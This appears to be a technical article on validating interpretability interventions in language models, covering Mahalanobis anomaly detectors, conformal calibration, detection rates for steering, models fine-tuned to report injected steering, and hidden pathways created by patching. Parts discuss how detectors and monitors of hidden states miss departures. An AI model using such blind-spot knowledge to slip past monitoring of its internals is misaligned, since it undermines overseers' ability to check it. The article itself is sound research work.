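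Saghir used nine numbers per text to summarise how the hidden states of Qwen3-0.6B change from layer to layer, including how much they change direction. To detect toxic messages, hate speech, jailbreaks and spam, Saghir used a regularized Mahalanobis distance, fitted on 200 to 250 normal texts for each task.

On hate speech, the distance had an AUROC of 0.444, slightly worse than guessing. A linear classifier trained on labelled examples reached 0.644 with the same nine features on the same held-out texts. So the features contained information about which texts were hateful, but the distance tended to rank them backward. The results for toxic messages were similar, at 0.457 and 0.656, although the uncertainty interval for the distance included 0.5.

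The average squared distance of a group $G$ from the reference mean $\mu$ splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_G[D^2] = \underbrace{(\nu_G - \mu)^\top P\,(\nu_G - \mu)}_{\text{centre}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Tr}(P\,C_G)}_{\text{spread}}$$

Here $\nu_G$ and $C_G$ are the group's own mean and covariance, and $P$ is the inverse of the regularized reference covariance. The table shows how much larger each part was for the anomalous texts than for the normal ones:

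| Held-out texts | Centre | Spread | Total | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic messages | +0.73 | −2.44 | −1.70 | 0.457 |
| Hate speech | +0.38 | −2.08 | −1.69 | 0.444 |
| Jailbreaks | +4.06 | −1.08 | +2.99 | 0.657 |
| Spam | +5.09 | +4.34 | +9.42 | 0.742 |

In all four tasks, the anomalous group's centre was farther from the reference mean than the normal group's. Toxic messages and hate speech still ranked as less anomalous than normal texts because they varied less, which outweighed the shift in their centre. This is the same effect as with house numbers, here in nine dimensions.

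The formula is also useful for predicting how interventions will score. Suppose the base prompts come from the same distribution as the reference set, and the detector uses the true mean and covariance:

| Edit | Centre | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| None, or copying whole states from similar prompts | 0 | $d$ |
| Adding a fixed steering vector $v$ | $v^\top \Sigma^{-1} v$ | $d$ |
| Replacing every state with the mean | 0 | 0 |
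| Replacing every state with a fixed state $c$ | $D(c)^2$ | 0 |

Steering with a fixed vector can only raise the average squared distance, so it shouldn't produce a backward ranking. Such steering can still be hard to detect, since a shift of 10 standard deviations in one direction adds 100 to a score that naturally varies by 90. Backward rankings are mainly a risk for edits that reduce variation, such as ablation to a constant, averaging or shrinking.

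Correcting for the spread doesn't reliably fix the ranking. Saghir moved each anomalous point toward or away from its group's centre until the two groups had equal spread. The AUROC rose from 0.444 to 0.545 for hate speech, but fell from 0.742 to 0.636 for spam, where the extra spread had been helping detection. On another set of toxic comments, the correction made the anomalous group's average squared distance larger than the normal group's, but the AUROC rose only from 0.467 to 0.488. AUROC depends on how individual texts compare with each other, which the group averages don't determine.

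Saghir also found that text length can make a detector look much better than it is. A different detector, adapted from a method for spotting hallucinations, had an AUROC of 0.919 on spam. When Saghir grouped the texts by number of tokens and sampled equal numbers of spam and normal messages from each group, the AUROC dropped to 0.530. On jailbreaks, it fell from 0.836 to 0.455. Matching also changes which texts are in the test, so the drop may not be entirely due to length. The AUROC of the nine-feature distance on spam rose slightly after matching, from 0.828 to 0.848.

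In an intervention experiment, the edited and unedited runs usually have the same prompt, so their lengths match. Length matters more when a researcher tests the detector on unusual texts. A detector that mostly responds to length could do very well on that test and still miss every edit.

The reversals did not depend on one model or one choice of features. Across five models from four families, the AUROC stayed on the same side of 0.5 in 19 of 20 comparisons, and the twentieth was at chance. A separate test on ironic tweets, with the method fixed in advance, also showed a reversal, with an AUROC of 0.435. But many tasks showed no reversal. Of ten further datasets, five had AUROCs clearly above 0.5, including 0.711 for prompt injections and 0.792 for a set of encyclopedia topics, and the other five were inconclusive.

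The direction varies by task, so always treating small distances as suspicious wouldn't fix the problem. Using labelled examples to choose the direction for each task raised the average AUROC over the four original tasks from 0.575 to 0.625, but this requires examples of the anomalies. For interventions, a researcher can create such examples by making off-distribution states with the same kind of edit as in the experiment, then check that they score higher than natural ones.

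## Setting the threshold and measuring what the detector misses

Once a researcher has checked that a detector ranks strange states above natural ones, how much they can conclude from a passed check depends on the detector's false-alarm rate and detection rate. The false-alarm rate is easy to control because it involves only natural states. The detection rate varies with the kind and size of the departure, so the researcher has to measure it by making off-distribution states on purpose, called planted departures, and counting how many the detector flags.

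### Calibrating on held-out natural states

The threshold should be set using natural states that were not used to fit the detector. The researcher splits the prompts into two groups, fits the detector on one, and scores the states from the other. Flagging everything above the 99th percentile of these held-out scores gives a false-alarm rate of about 1%, whatever the shape of the distribution.

A conformal p-value makes this exact for small samples. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, analyze its use for finding outliers. With $n$ calibration states $x_i$ and an anomaly score $T$, the p-value of an edited state is

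$$p(\hat h) = \frac{1 + \#\{i : T(x_i) \ge T(\hat h)\}}{n + 1}.$$

If the edited state were another draw from the natural states, its score would be equally likely to take any rank among the $n+1$ scores, so a p-value of 0.01 or less would occur at most 1% of the time.

With $n$ calibration states, the smallest possible p-value is $1/(n+1)$. The ten-state example from the first section had only five natural scores, so even the state that scored 9 gets a p-value of $1/6$. Flagging anything at the 1% level takes at least 99 calibration states.

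The guarantee holds on average over calibration sets, but a researcher has only one. With 99 calibration states and a threshold at the highest score, the false-alarm rate averages 1%, but one calibration set in twenty gives a rate above 3%. With 999 states, the rate falls between about 0.5% and 1.7% for 95% of calibration sets. Bates and colleagues also construct more cautious p-values that hold for a chosen share of calibration sets, though using them sometimes means missing more outliers. All these figures assume independent calibration states, so ten states from one prompt don't count as ten independent states.

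The check should cover both tails, because mean ablation and shrinking can produce scores that are too low. One way is to compute a p-value for each tail and double the smaller one. With $n$ calibration states, the smallest possible p-value is then $2/(n+1)$, so testing at the 1% level requires at least 199 calibration states.

### Checking many states

An edit at one position can change the hidden states in every later layer, both at that position and at the positions after it. If a researcher tests 20 token positions in each of 32 layers, with a 1% false-alarm rate per test, an unedited prompt will produce 6.4 false alarms on average.

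The Bonferroni correction, the simplest, divides the significance level by the number of tests. Each test here would have to run at $0.01/640$, which requires at least 63,999 calibration states for each position and layer. Another method needs less calibration data because it reduces each run to one number. The researcher standardises the scores at each position and layer, takes the largest of the 640, and does the same for each held-out natural prompt. Comparing the edited run's maximum with the natural maxima gives one p-value per prompt. This requires only 99 calibration prompts for the 1% level, and it works however strongly the 640 scores depend on each other.

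The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is better for listing which of many edited prompts went wrong, because it limits the expected share of natural states among those flagged. All the p-values depend on the same calibration set, which makes some statistical methods invalid, but Bates and colleagues prove that this procedure still limits that share on average over calibration sets.

They also prove that Fisher's combination test, which adds up $-2\log p$ over many states to check whether any are outliers, raises too many false alarms. An unlucky calibration set shifts all the p-values the same way, and the sum accumulates the error. With three test states for each calibration state (say, 3,000 edited states and 1,000 calibration states), a nominal 5% false-alarm rate is really 20.5%, and it approaches 50% as the number of test states grows. Adjusting the critical value fixes this.

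All of these corrections keep the detector from flagging natural states, but a stricter threshold also makes it easier for researchers to conclude that an intervention was realistic. When they want to show this, the stricter threshold is often the less cautious choice, unlike in most of science, where a false alarm is a false discovery. It's therefore better to name a few positions and layers in advance than to check everything and correct heavily. For the same reason, a false-alarm rate of 5% or 10% can be more cautious than 1%.

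### A cut-off of 2 in 4,096 dimensions

The library in *reward-lens* shows what can go wrong without calibration. It flags any patched activation whose Mahalanobis distance is above 2, a threshold the paper gives "in σ units". This would be reasonable in one dimension, where about 5% of a Gaussian lies more than 2 standard deviations from the mean. In 10 dimensions, however, 95% of natural states would exceed the threshold. The paper's reward models have 4,096 dimensions, where natural states lie at a distance of about 64, so the stated rule would flag practically all of them.

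Neither the paper nor the library's package page mentions rescaling the distance by dimension, though the code might do it. The obvious rescaling, dividing by $\sqrt{4096} = 64$, wouldn't make 2 a good cut-off either. Natural states would sit at about 1, with a standard deviation of 0.011, and a state would need to move about 111 standard deviations in a single direction to reach 2. So the default of 2 flags nearly every state without rescaling and almost none with it. Shrinkage would change the scale again. Setting the threshold at an empirical percentile avoids the problem, because the percentile adapts to whatever formula the code uses.

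By default, the library copies a component's output from the run on a dispreferred answer into the run on a preferred one. A calibrated marginal detector fitted to both kinds of answer would flag these copies only at about its false-alarm rate, which the threshold sets, so most of the flags in such an experiment would be false alarms.

The library then classifies flagged patches by their effect on the model's output, which for a reward model is a score for the answer. If a patch changes the score by less than 10% of the original score difference between the two answers, the library labels the departure harmless; otherwise, it labels it "pernicious". It also reports a reliability score, which is one minus the share of components with pernicious patches, and warns the user if this score is below 0.7.

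This rule probably mislabels many good experiments, since researchers patch components in order to find large effects. For one pair of answers in Skywork, one of the two reward models, the three largest patching effects were 30.3, 11.5 and 6.1. The average score difference for pairs of that type was 6.4, so a typical cut-off would be about 0.6. All three patches would count as pernicious if the detector flagged them. Yet the paper gives an ordinary explanation for such large effects, that later layers can't make up for damage to early ones. If the detector flags everything, the reliability score is the share of components that have little effect when patched.

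A small effect doesn't rule out harm either, because an edit could disable the normal mechanism and switch on a hidden pathway that produces nearly the same output. We therefore can't tell from the size of an effect whether a departure was harmful.

### The detection rate of a general test

Even a perfectly calibrated Mahalanobis detector can miss nearly everything. Suppose natural states are Gaussian with $d = 4096$, the researcher knows the true mean and covariance, and an edit shifts each state by $a$ standard deviations in one direction. The squared distance then has

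$$\text{mean } d + a^2, \qquad \text{variance } 2d + 4a^2.$$

For natural states, $a = 0$, so the mean is 4,096 and the standard deviation is about 90. The threshold for a 1% false-alarm rate is about 4,309. A shift of 5 raises the mean by only 25, to 4,121. A shift of 10 raises it to 4,196, which is still more than a standard deviation below the threshold. The middle column of this table shows the resulting detection rates:

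| Shift, in standard deviations | General test | Test aimed at the direction |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.3% | 75% |
| 5 | 2% | 99.6% |
| 10 | 11% | over 99.9% |
| 15 | 55% | over 99.9% |
| 20 | 97% | over 99.9% |

These rates assume a threshold on large distances only. Splitting the 1% between both tails lowers the detection rate for a shift of 10 to about 7%. Detection rates would probably be even lower on real hidden states. If natural states also vary by 10% in overall scale, as in an earlier example, the standard deviation of the squared distance is about 820, and the detection rate for a shift of 10 drops to between 1% and 2%.

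Raising the false-alarm rate increases the detection rate. In the original Gaussian example, a 10% false-alarm rate gives a detection rate of 43% for a shift of 10. Taking the maximum score over many positions and layers makes a shift at one of them harder to detect. If the 640 scores from before were independent, a shift of 10 in one of them would raise the chance of flagging the run from the 1% false-alarm rate to only about 1.1%.

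### Tests aimed at a known direction

The general test is weak because it adds up noise from 4,096 directions to look for a change in one. A researcher who knows which direction to check can use a much stronger test. *Steering Awareness* (Fonseca Rivera and Africa, 2025) derives the best such test for steering, assuming that natural states are Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$. Steering by $\alpha v$ moves the mean to $\mu + \alpha v$ and leaves the covariance unchanged.

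For a given false-alarm rate, the most powerful test between two fully specified distributions is to threshold the ratio of their likelihoods (this is the Neyman-Pearson lemma). The logarithm of the ratio is

$$\alpha\, v^\top \Sigma^{-1}(\hat h - \mu) - \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha^2\, v^\top \Sigma^{-1} v.$$

Only the first term depends on the state, so it is enough to threshold

$$s = v^\top \Sigma^{-1}(\hat h - \mu).$$

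Let $\delta = v^\top \Sigma^{-1} v$. Then $s$ has variance $\delta$ in both cases, with mean 0 for natural states and $\alpha\delta$ for steered ones. Dividing by $\sqrt\delta$ gives a number with standard deviation 1, which steering shifts by the signal-to-noise ratio

$$\mathrm{SNR} = \alpha\sqrt{v^\top \Sigma^{-1} v}.$$

A 1% false-alarm rate puts the threshold at 2.33, so the detection rate is $\Phi(\mathrm{SNR} - 2.33)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian. The right-hand column of the table lists these rates. The SNR equals the shift $a$ in the general test, where it moves the mean by $a^2$ against noise with standard deviation $\sqrt{2d}$. Here the mean moves by $a$ against noise with standard deviation 1, so the detection rate for a given $a$ doesn't depend on the dimension $d$.

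The factor $\Sigma^{-1}$ makes the test sensitive to broken correlations. Suppose two coordinates each have a standard deviation of 1, the correlation between them is 0.99, and steering adds 1 to the first. This is an unremarkable shift of one standard deviation in the first coordinate alone. But $\delta = 1/(1 - 0.99^2) \approx 50$, so the SNR is about 7. The steered state is easy to detect because its first coordinate is unusually large given its second.

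Fonseca Rivera and Africa acknowledge that the Gaussian assumption is only a convenient approximation. Because the network is deterministic, they use the Gaussian to describe variation across similar prompts around a baseline $\mu(x)$ that depends on the prompt $x$. The mean of a suitable reference set is a better baseline than the unedited state, because with the unedited state the test would flag every edit, however small. The detection rates in the table depend on the Gaussian assumption, but the threshold doesn't have to, since a researcher can compute $s$ on held-out natural states and use conformal p-values.

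An aimed test misses most other departures. A shift $w$ with $v^\top\Sigma^{-1}w = 0$ doesn't change $s$, so the test catches it only at the false-alarm rate. One compromise is to test all 4,096 principal directions separately, each at the two-sided level of $0.01/4096$. In the Gaussian example, this catches a shift of 5 along one of those directions about 61% of the time, compared with 2% for the general test. But a shift of the same size spread evenly over all the directions moves the state by only 0.08 standard deviations along each, and the separate tests will nearly always miss it.

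### A model trained to detect steering

Fonseca Rivera and Africa also trained language models to report steering of their own hidden states, a good example of a detector that does very well on the kinds of departure it was trained on. They made a steering vector for each of 500 concepts by taking the hidden state on the prompt "Tell me about [concept]" and subtracting the average hidden state for 152 everyday words. They added these vectors about two-thirds of the way through the network and fine-tuned seven models to output whether a thought had been injected and what it was about.

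On 121 concepts that were not in the training data, the best model, Qwen 2.5 32B, detected 95.5% of injections, up from 7.9% before fine-tuning. Results varied a lot between models, and Llama 3 8B detected only 43.3%.

The detector raised no false alarms on any model in the main test's 125 clean trials, which is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 2.4% (at 95% confidence). In a separate comparison of token positions, the false-alarm rates on Gemma 2 9B were 4% to 6%.

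To see what the detector was responding to, they gave Gemma vectors built in other ways, all rescaled to the same length:

| Vector | Cosine with the training type | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means (training type) | 1.000 | 89% |
| Weights of a logistic regression | 0.856 | 91% |
| Weights of a ridge regression | 0.699 | 64% |
| First principal component | 0.287 | 1% |
| Random direction | 0.002 | 0% |

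The model had learned to recognise a family of directions, and it barely responded to equally large edits outside that family. Training partly explains the result for random directions, because an eighth of the detection training examples contained random noise of matching length and were labelled "no injection". The result for the principal component is stronger evidence, because the training set had no such examples for it.

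The aimed test predicts this dependence on direction, but it predicts the effect of strength less well. Gemma's detection rate was 0% at strength 0.5, 56% at strength 1 and 94% at strength 2. Fonseca Rivera and Africa consider these rates consistent with their formula, but when fitted to the last two, the formula predicts 29% at strength 0.5 and a false-alarm rate of about 11%. The real transition is sharper, so the formula is better for judging which edits are detectable than for calculating exact rates.

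A researcher who validated this detector on differences of means would report a detection rate of around 90%. If they then used it to check an edit along a principal component, a pass would be almost no evidence that the edited hidden states were normal.

### How much a pass should change one's mind

Bayes' rule turns a detection rate into a statement about the edited state. Let $\pi$ be the probability, before the check, that the state has a departure of a certain kind and size. With detection rate $\beta$ and false-alarm rate $\alpha$ (no longer the steering strength),

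$$P(\text{departure} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{\pi(1-\beta)}{\pi(1-\beta) + (1-\pi)(1-\alpha)}.$$

For a shift of 10 standard deviations, the general test has $\beta = 0.11$. With even prior odds and $\alpha = 0.01$, the probability after a pass is $0.89/(0.89 + 0.99)$, or about 47%. Other cases follow in the same way:

| Detection rate | After a pass, from 50% | After a pass, from 90% |
|---|---|---|
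| 11% | 47% | 89% |
| 55% | 31% | 80% |
| 99% | 1% | 8% |

The right-hand column matters because the prior probability that an intervention produces unnatural states is often high. Grant and colleagues found departures from natural states in all three kinds of intervention they measured, so a researcher using one of those methods shouldn't start by assuming that the edited states are probably natural.

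A flag from the same weak test is strong evidence of a departure. If the prior probability of a departure is 50%, the detection rate is 11% and the false-alarm rate is 1%, the probability of a departure after a flag is $0.11/0.12$, or about 92%. A weak detector can therefore be useful for finding problems, even though the absence of a flag is little evidence that there are none.

Testing an edit on many prompts can give stronger evidence than testing it on one. Suppose a researcher applies the same edit to 20 independent prompts, and either all of the edited states have a shift of 10 or none do. If all 20 pass, the odds of a departure fall by a factor of $(0.89/0.99)^{20} \approx 0.12$, so a 50% probability falls to about 11%. Running 20 similar detectors on one state wouldn't have this effect, because they would mostly make the same mistakes.

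### Passing a test is not equivalence

The usual check assumes that the edited state is natural and looks for evidence against this. Finding none doesn't show that the state is natural, and a bad enough detector will never find any. In equivalence testing, the researcher chooses a margin, the smallest departure from natural states that would matter, and starts by assuming the departure is at least that large. The test supports the claim that the edit stayed close to natural states only if it finds evidence against that assumption.

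In the 4,096-dimensional example, suppose the margin is a shift of 10 standard deviations and the researcher accepts a 5% chance of wrongly declaring a state close enough. Only 5% of states with that shift have a squared distance below about 4,045, so the edited state must fall below that value, whereas the ordinary test accepts anything up to 4,309. Only about 29% of natural states would pass the stricter test, so the general test usually can't support a claim of equivalence for a single state, even when the claim is true.

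The researcher can rule out a common shift of 10 by averaging the squared distances of many edited states. With 100 independent states, the average has a standard deviation of about 9, and a value below about 4,181 rules out the shift. Natural states would average about 4,096, so they would almost always pass. This assumes that the edit only shifts states. If it also reduces their variation, the two effects could cancel, as they do when ablation and steering offset each other. The average also can't rule out large departures in a few of the 100 states.

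Researchers can't determine the margin from statistics. A shift of 10 along a direction that later layers don't use may not matter, while a shift of 2 along another direction could switch on a hidden pathway. How small the margin should be also depends on what the researcher wants to claim.

### Planting departures

The detection rates above come from a formula. For real hidden states, a researcher has to measure them:

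1. Take natural states that played no part in fitting or calibrating the detector.
2. Apply the same kind of edit as in the experiment, but in a way that is sure to produce a departure of known size. For steering, this could mean adding the vector until the state is 5, 10 or 20 natural standard deviations out along it.
3. Run the detector with its threshold already fixed.
4. Record the share it flags, separately for each kind and size of edit.

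The most useful summary is the smallest shift that the detector catches 95% of the time. In the Gaussian example, at a 1% false-alarm rate, this is about 19 standard deviations for the general test and 4 for the aimed test. Passing the general test is therefore decent evidence against a shift of 19 standard deviations but very little evidence against a shift of 5.

Catching every planted departure doesn't show that the miss rate is zero. If the true miss rate is $m$, the chance of no misses in $N$ independent trials is $(1-m)^N$. To rule out a miss rate of 5% or more with 95% confidence, this has to be at most 0.05 when $m = 0.05$:

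$$N \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.95} \approx 58.4$$

To rule out a miss rate of 5% or more with 95% confidence, the researcher needs to test the detector on 59 planted departures with no misses. Ruling out a miss rate of 1% or more takes 299. If the detector misses one, the 5% test needs 93 departures instead of 59. Each kind and size of departure needs its own full count, and testing one prompt at 59 strengths doesn't give 59 independent trials. If the researcher adjusts the detector after seeing the misses, the count has to start again with new prompts.

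The measurement also needs to be repeated for each model. In computer vision, *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz) found that the performance of Mahalanobis detectors varied widely between pretrained models and could change substantially with pretraining data and fine-tuning.

### Departures that nobody planted

Testing a detector on planted departures measures how well it catches similar ones. To rule out unknown kinds of departure, a researcher also needs a reason to think the detector will catch those. Zhang and colleagues' theorem, described earlier, implies that any such reason depends on assumptions. Work on learnability helps identify which assumptions would be enough.

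Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, call anomaly detection learnable for a family of pairs of natural and anomalous distributions if some algorithm, trained on enough natural examples and no anomalous ones, gets close to the best possible error rate for every pair in the family. They prove that it isn't learnable when the family contains every possible pair.

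Natural examples alone can't determine the best threshold, partly because natural and edited states can overlap. Suppose a component naturally writes 4 on 10% of prompts, and an edit produces 4 half of the time and otherwise some value that never occurs naturally. If a share $q$ of the states under test are edited, accepting 4 misclassifies $0.5q$ of all states, and rejecting it misclassifies $0.1(1-q)$. Accepting 4 therefore causes fewer errors only when $q$ is below $1/6$. The better choice depends on $q$ and on how often edited states equal 4, and natural examples provide no information about either, however many are collected.

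Fang and colleagues show that detection can remain unlearnable even if the two distributions never overlap. Their result applies to common kinds of detector, such as fully connected neural networks, unless there are only finitely many possible inputs. A later paper, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), proves similar results for AUROC. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) removes the restriction on the kind of detector. Any finite sample of natural states has gaps, and the sample is consistent with either natural states or anomalies filling a given gap.

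They also show that detection becomes learnable if every anomaly is more than some known distance $\tau$ from every possible natural state. Their method accepts a point only if the examples so far rule out an anomaly there. With a gap of $\tau$, it accepts everything within $\tau$ of a natural example, which makes it the nearest-neighbour detector with $k = 1$ and a threshold of $\tau$. It never accepts an anomaly, and its false-alarm rate goes to zero as the number of examples grows.

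If natural states fill a ball of radius $2\tau$ in 4,096 dimensions, covering most of it with balls of radius $\tau$ takes on the order of $2^{4096}$ examples, or about $10^{1233}$. Hidden states probably occupy a much smaller region, which would reduce the number, but 100,000 states may still be too few.

Interventions don't guarantee a gap between natural and edited states either, because a researcher can steer with any strength down to zero. The gap has to come from the margin in the equivalence test, which requires the detector to catch only departures above a certain size.

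Fang and colleagues conclude that we should design different algorithms for different situations rather than expect one to work everywhere. This is less discouraging for interventions than for anomaly detection in general, because the researcher knows how they made the edit and only has to detect the kinds of strange state it could plausibly produce. For steering with a known vector, the possible problems include moving too far along the vector and breaking its usual correlations with other directions, and a targeted test covers both.

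It's harder to list the possible departures for a learned edit, such as a rotation found by distributed alignment search, because the search can use directions the researcher never considered. Liu and Chen's planted pathways, which kept every neuron within its natural range, show how such an edit could pass a check that looks reasonable. As a partial remedy, the researcher can choose and tune the detector using some kinds of departure, such as steering and zero ablation, and then measure its detection rate on each of the others, such as coordinate patches and autoencoder reconstructions with known errors. For edits whose departures are hard to predict, the lowest of these rates is safer to use in Bayes' rule than the average, although a kind that nobody planted could have an even lower rate.

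## Finding out whether a departure changes the mechanism

A detector can show that an edited state is unlike natural ones, but not whether the experiment went wrong. The later layers may ignore the difference or respond to it through units that are inactive on real inputs. How unusual the state is depends only on the state and the reference set, so judging whether the difference is harmful requires knowing what the later layers do with the state and what the researcher wants to claim.

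### The behavioural null-space

Let $\psi$ be the computation a researcher cares about, such as everything after the edited layer. Grant and colleagues define its behavioural null-space, relative to a set of states $X$, as the shifts that never change its output:

$$\mathcal{N}(\psi, X) = \{v : \psi(x + v) = \psi(x) \text{ for all } x \in X\}$$

The simplest case is a single matrix $W$. If $Wv = 0$, then $W(h + v) = Wh$, so adding $v$ has no effect on anything after $W$. Each MLP layer in GPT-2 small has 3,072 hidden neurons, which write to the 768-dimensional residual stream through one matrix. At least $3072 - 768 = 2304$ dimensions of the neurons' activity therefore have no effect on any later layer. An edit could change the activity greatly along those dimensions, and a detector fitted to the neurons would correctly flag the result as anomalous, but the rest of the network would receive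 exactly the same input.

Fewer departures are harmless in the residual stream, because many components read from it. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) checked the stream after layer 8 of the same model in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* and found no direction that leaves every later component unaffected.

A departure can also be harmless because later layers respond to many different values in the same way. Grant and colleagues give the example of a variable that affects the output only through its sign. Suppose natural states are either $(1, 2)$ or $(5, 10)$, and the network uses only the sign of the second coordinate. Copying that coordinate from the first state into the second gives $(5, 2)$, which never occurs naturally. The sign is still positive, so the output is the same as for $(5, 10)$.

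Whether such a departure is harmless depends on the claim. If a later unit adds two neurons together, shifting them by $3$ and $-3$ doesn't change the sum, so the edit is harmless for a claim about the sum but not for one about how much each neuron contributes. A researcher who wants to show that some direction has no effect has to make this kind of edit.

### A unit that fires only after patching

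Grant and colleagues also construct a small circuit in which a departure does change the mechanism. It takes a state of four numbers and computes three units, where ReLU replaces negative values with zero:

$$u_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(0.75h_1 + 0.25h_2 + 0.5h_4 - 0.5)$$
$$u_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_2 - 0.5)$$
$$u_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4)$$

The score is $u_1 + u_2 + u_3$, and a positive score means class A. Each class has two natural states. The class means are $(0.5, 0.5, 1, 0)$ for A and $(0, 0, 1, 0.5)$ for B, so the mean difference is $\delta = (0.5, 0.5, 0, -0.5)$. Adding $\delta$ to the two B states should turn them into A states:

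| State | Vector | $u_1$ | $u_2$ | $u_3$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $A_1$ | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| $A_2$ | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| $B_1$ | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $B_2$ | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $p = B_1 + \delta$ | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $q = B_2 + \delta$ | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Mean of A | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

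The patch flips the decision both times, but for $p$ the whole score comes from $u_3$, which is inactive on all four natural states. Grant and colleagues call this a hidden pathway, meaning a unit, direction or circuit that is inactive on natural states but becomes active and affects behaviour under an intervention. An experimenter who saw only the flipped decision would conclude that $\delta$ captures how the circuit recognises class A, although $p$ is classified as A without either of the units that natural A states use.

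For $q$, no new unit fires, and the three units have exactly the values they have for $A_1$, so later layers receive the same input in both cases. But $q$ is still off-distribution, because its fourth coordinate is 0.5 and every natural A state has 0 there. That coordinate adds the 0.25 that pushes $u_1$ over its threshold. The departure is harmless for a claim about what happens after these units, but not for a claim about what makes $u_1$ fire.

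Distance doesn't separate the two cases, because $p$ and $q$ are both 0.5 from the mean of class A and 0.87 from the nearest natural state of either class. They differ only in the sign of the fourth coordinate, so any class-A detector that treats positive and negative values of that coordinate alike will give them the same score.

Grant and colleagues then project the patched states onto the convex hull of class A, the set of all weighted averages of its natural states. After the projection, the hidden unit switches off and the decision no longer flips. They take this as confirmation that the departure drove the original effect.

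But the projection lands on the mean of A, which the circuit scores 0 and so doesn't classify as A. The flip would therefore have failed however the state got there. The hull here is the line of points $(a, 1-a, 1, 0)$ with $a$ between 0 and 1. The score is $0.5a - 0.25$ when $a > 0.5$ and $0.5 - a$ when $a < 0.5$, so every point on the line counts as class A except the midpoint, which is the mean. A state inside the hull need not behave like a natural one, so projecting onto the hull isn't a clean test of what caused the flip. Setting $u_3$ to zero by hand is a more direct test, and it lowers the score of $p$ from 0.5 to 0.

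### Changes that appear only in another context

A hidden pathway can be active without affecting the answer in the contexts that the researcher tests. Grant and colleagues call the result a dormant behavioural change, meaning that the shift is in the null-space for some contexts but not for all of them. Their example adds an output layer with three classes to the same circuit, and a number $c$ that comes from elsewhere in the context:

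$$y_A = u_1 + u_2 + 0.5u_3, \qquad y_B = 0.25, \qquad y_C = u_3 + c - 1$$

The network's answer is the letter with the largest output, and ties go to the earlier letter. For $p$, the outputs are $0.25$, $0.25$ and $c - 0.5$. The answer is therefore A, as intended, unless $c$ exceeds 0.75, when it becomes C.

To judge whether this is abnormal, we need to know when natural states lead to C. Grant and colleagues give a threshold of 1, which is where $y_C$ becomes positive when $u_3 = 0$. But $y_C$ must also exceed the other outputs, and $y_B$ is always 0.25. This requires $c > 1.25$ for $A_1$, $B_1$ and $B_2$, and $c > 1.5$ for $A_2$. The abnormal range is therefore 0.75 to 1.25, twice as wide as the paper's figures imply. In an experiment where $c$ never exceeds 0.7, the patch would work every time.

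Randomly sampling contexts helps only if the abnormal range is common. If 1% of contexts fall in it, a random sample of 100 will miss it about 37% of the time. Grant and colleagues note that testing every context is infeasible, and recommend both reporting any departure outside the null-space and testing whether the effect depends on context.

### The subspace-patching illusion

Hidden pathways don't need a threshold. In another of Grant and colleagues' examples, the output is

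$$y = h_1 - h_2 + 0.5h_3 + 0.5h_4,$$

and $h_1 = h_2$ on every natural state, so the first two coordinates always cancel. The natural state $(1, 1, 1, 1)$ gives $y = 1$, and $(3, 3, -1, -1)$ gives $y = -1$. Copying only the second coordinate from the latter into the former gives $(1, 3, 1, 1)$ and $y = -1$, exactly the source's output. It looks as if the second coordinate carries the decision, although naturally the third and fourth do. Grant and colleagues think exact cancellation of this kind is unlikely in practical models, but say it could arise when the inputs to a layer vary in only a few directions.

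Makelov and colleagues had already described essentially the same problem in a form that a search for directions can run into. Patching along a unit direction $d$, from a source state $s$ into a base state $h$, adds $(d \cdot (s - h))\,d$. If the output responds linearly with weights $w$, it changes by

$$(w \cdot d)\,(d \cdot (s - h)).$$

A patch therefore needs a direction along which the two states differ and to which the output responds. These two properties can come from unrelated directions:

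- A disconnected direction differs between the states, but nothing later reads it.
- A dormant direction can change the output, but has the same value in both states.

Patching along the disconnected direction or the dormant direction alone does nothing, but patching along their sum uses the variation in the disconnected direction to move the state along the dormant one.

Their toy network turns an input $x$ into the state $(x, 0, x)$ and computes the output with weights $(0, 2, 1)$, so the output equals $x$. Only the third coordinate carries the signal, because the first is disconnected (its weight is 0) and the second is dormant (its value is always 0). For a base input of 1 and a source input of 3, the states are $(1, 0, 1)$ and $(3, 0, 3)$. Patching the third coordinate gives $(1, 0, 3)$ and an output of 3, which is correct. Patching along $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ gives $(2, 1, 1)$, and the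 output is again $2 \cdot 1 + 1 = 3$, even though this patch leaves the third coordinate unchanged.

Makelov and colleagues looked for this in a real model using the indirect-object task described above, in which GPT-2 small has to finish a sentence about John and Mary with the name that appears only once. Previous work had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write a signal about whether the repeated name came first or second, and that heads in layers 9 to 11 use it to attend to the other name. The layer 8 MLP sits between these two groups of heads, but that work found that it contributes little to the task.

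Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search to find one direction in that MLP's neuron activations and another in the residual stream after layer 8. They patched between prompts that differed only in the order of the names, and tested on new names and templates. The table shows how much of the logit difference between the right and wrong names each patch removed. At 100% the average difference is zero, and above 100% it changes sign.

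| Patched part | Logit difference removed |
|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% |
| The part of that direction that can affect later layers | 13.5% |
| The disconnected part | 0% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% |
| The part of that direction that the name-copying heads can read | 127.5% |

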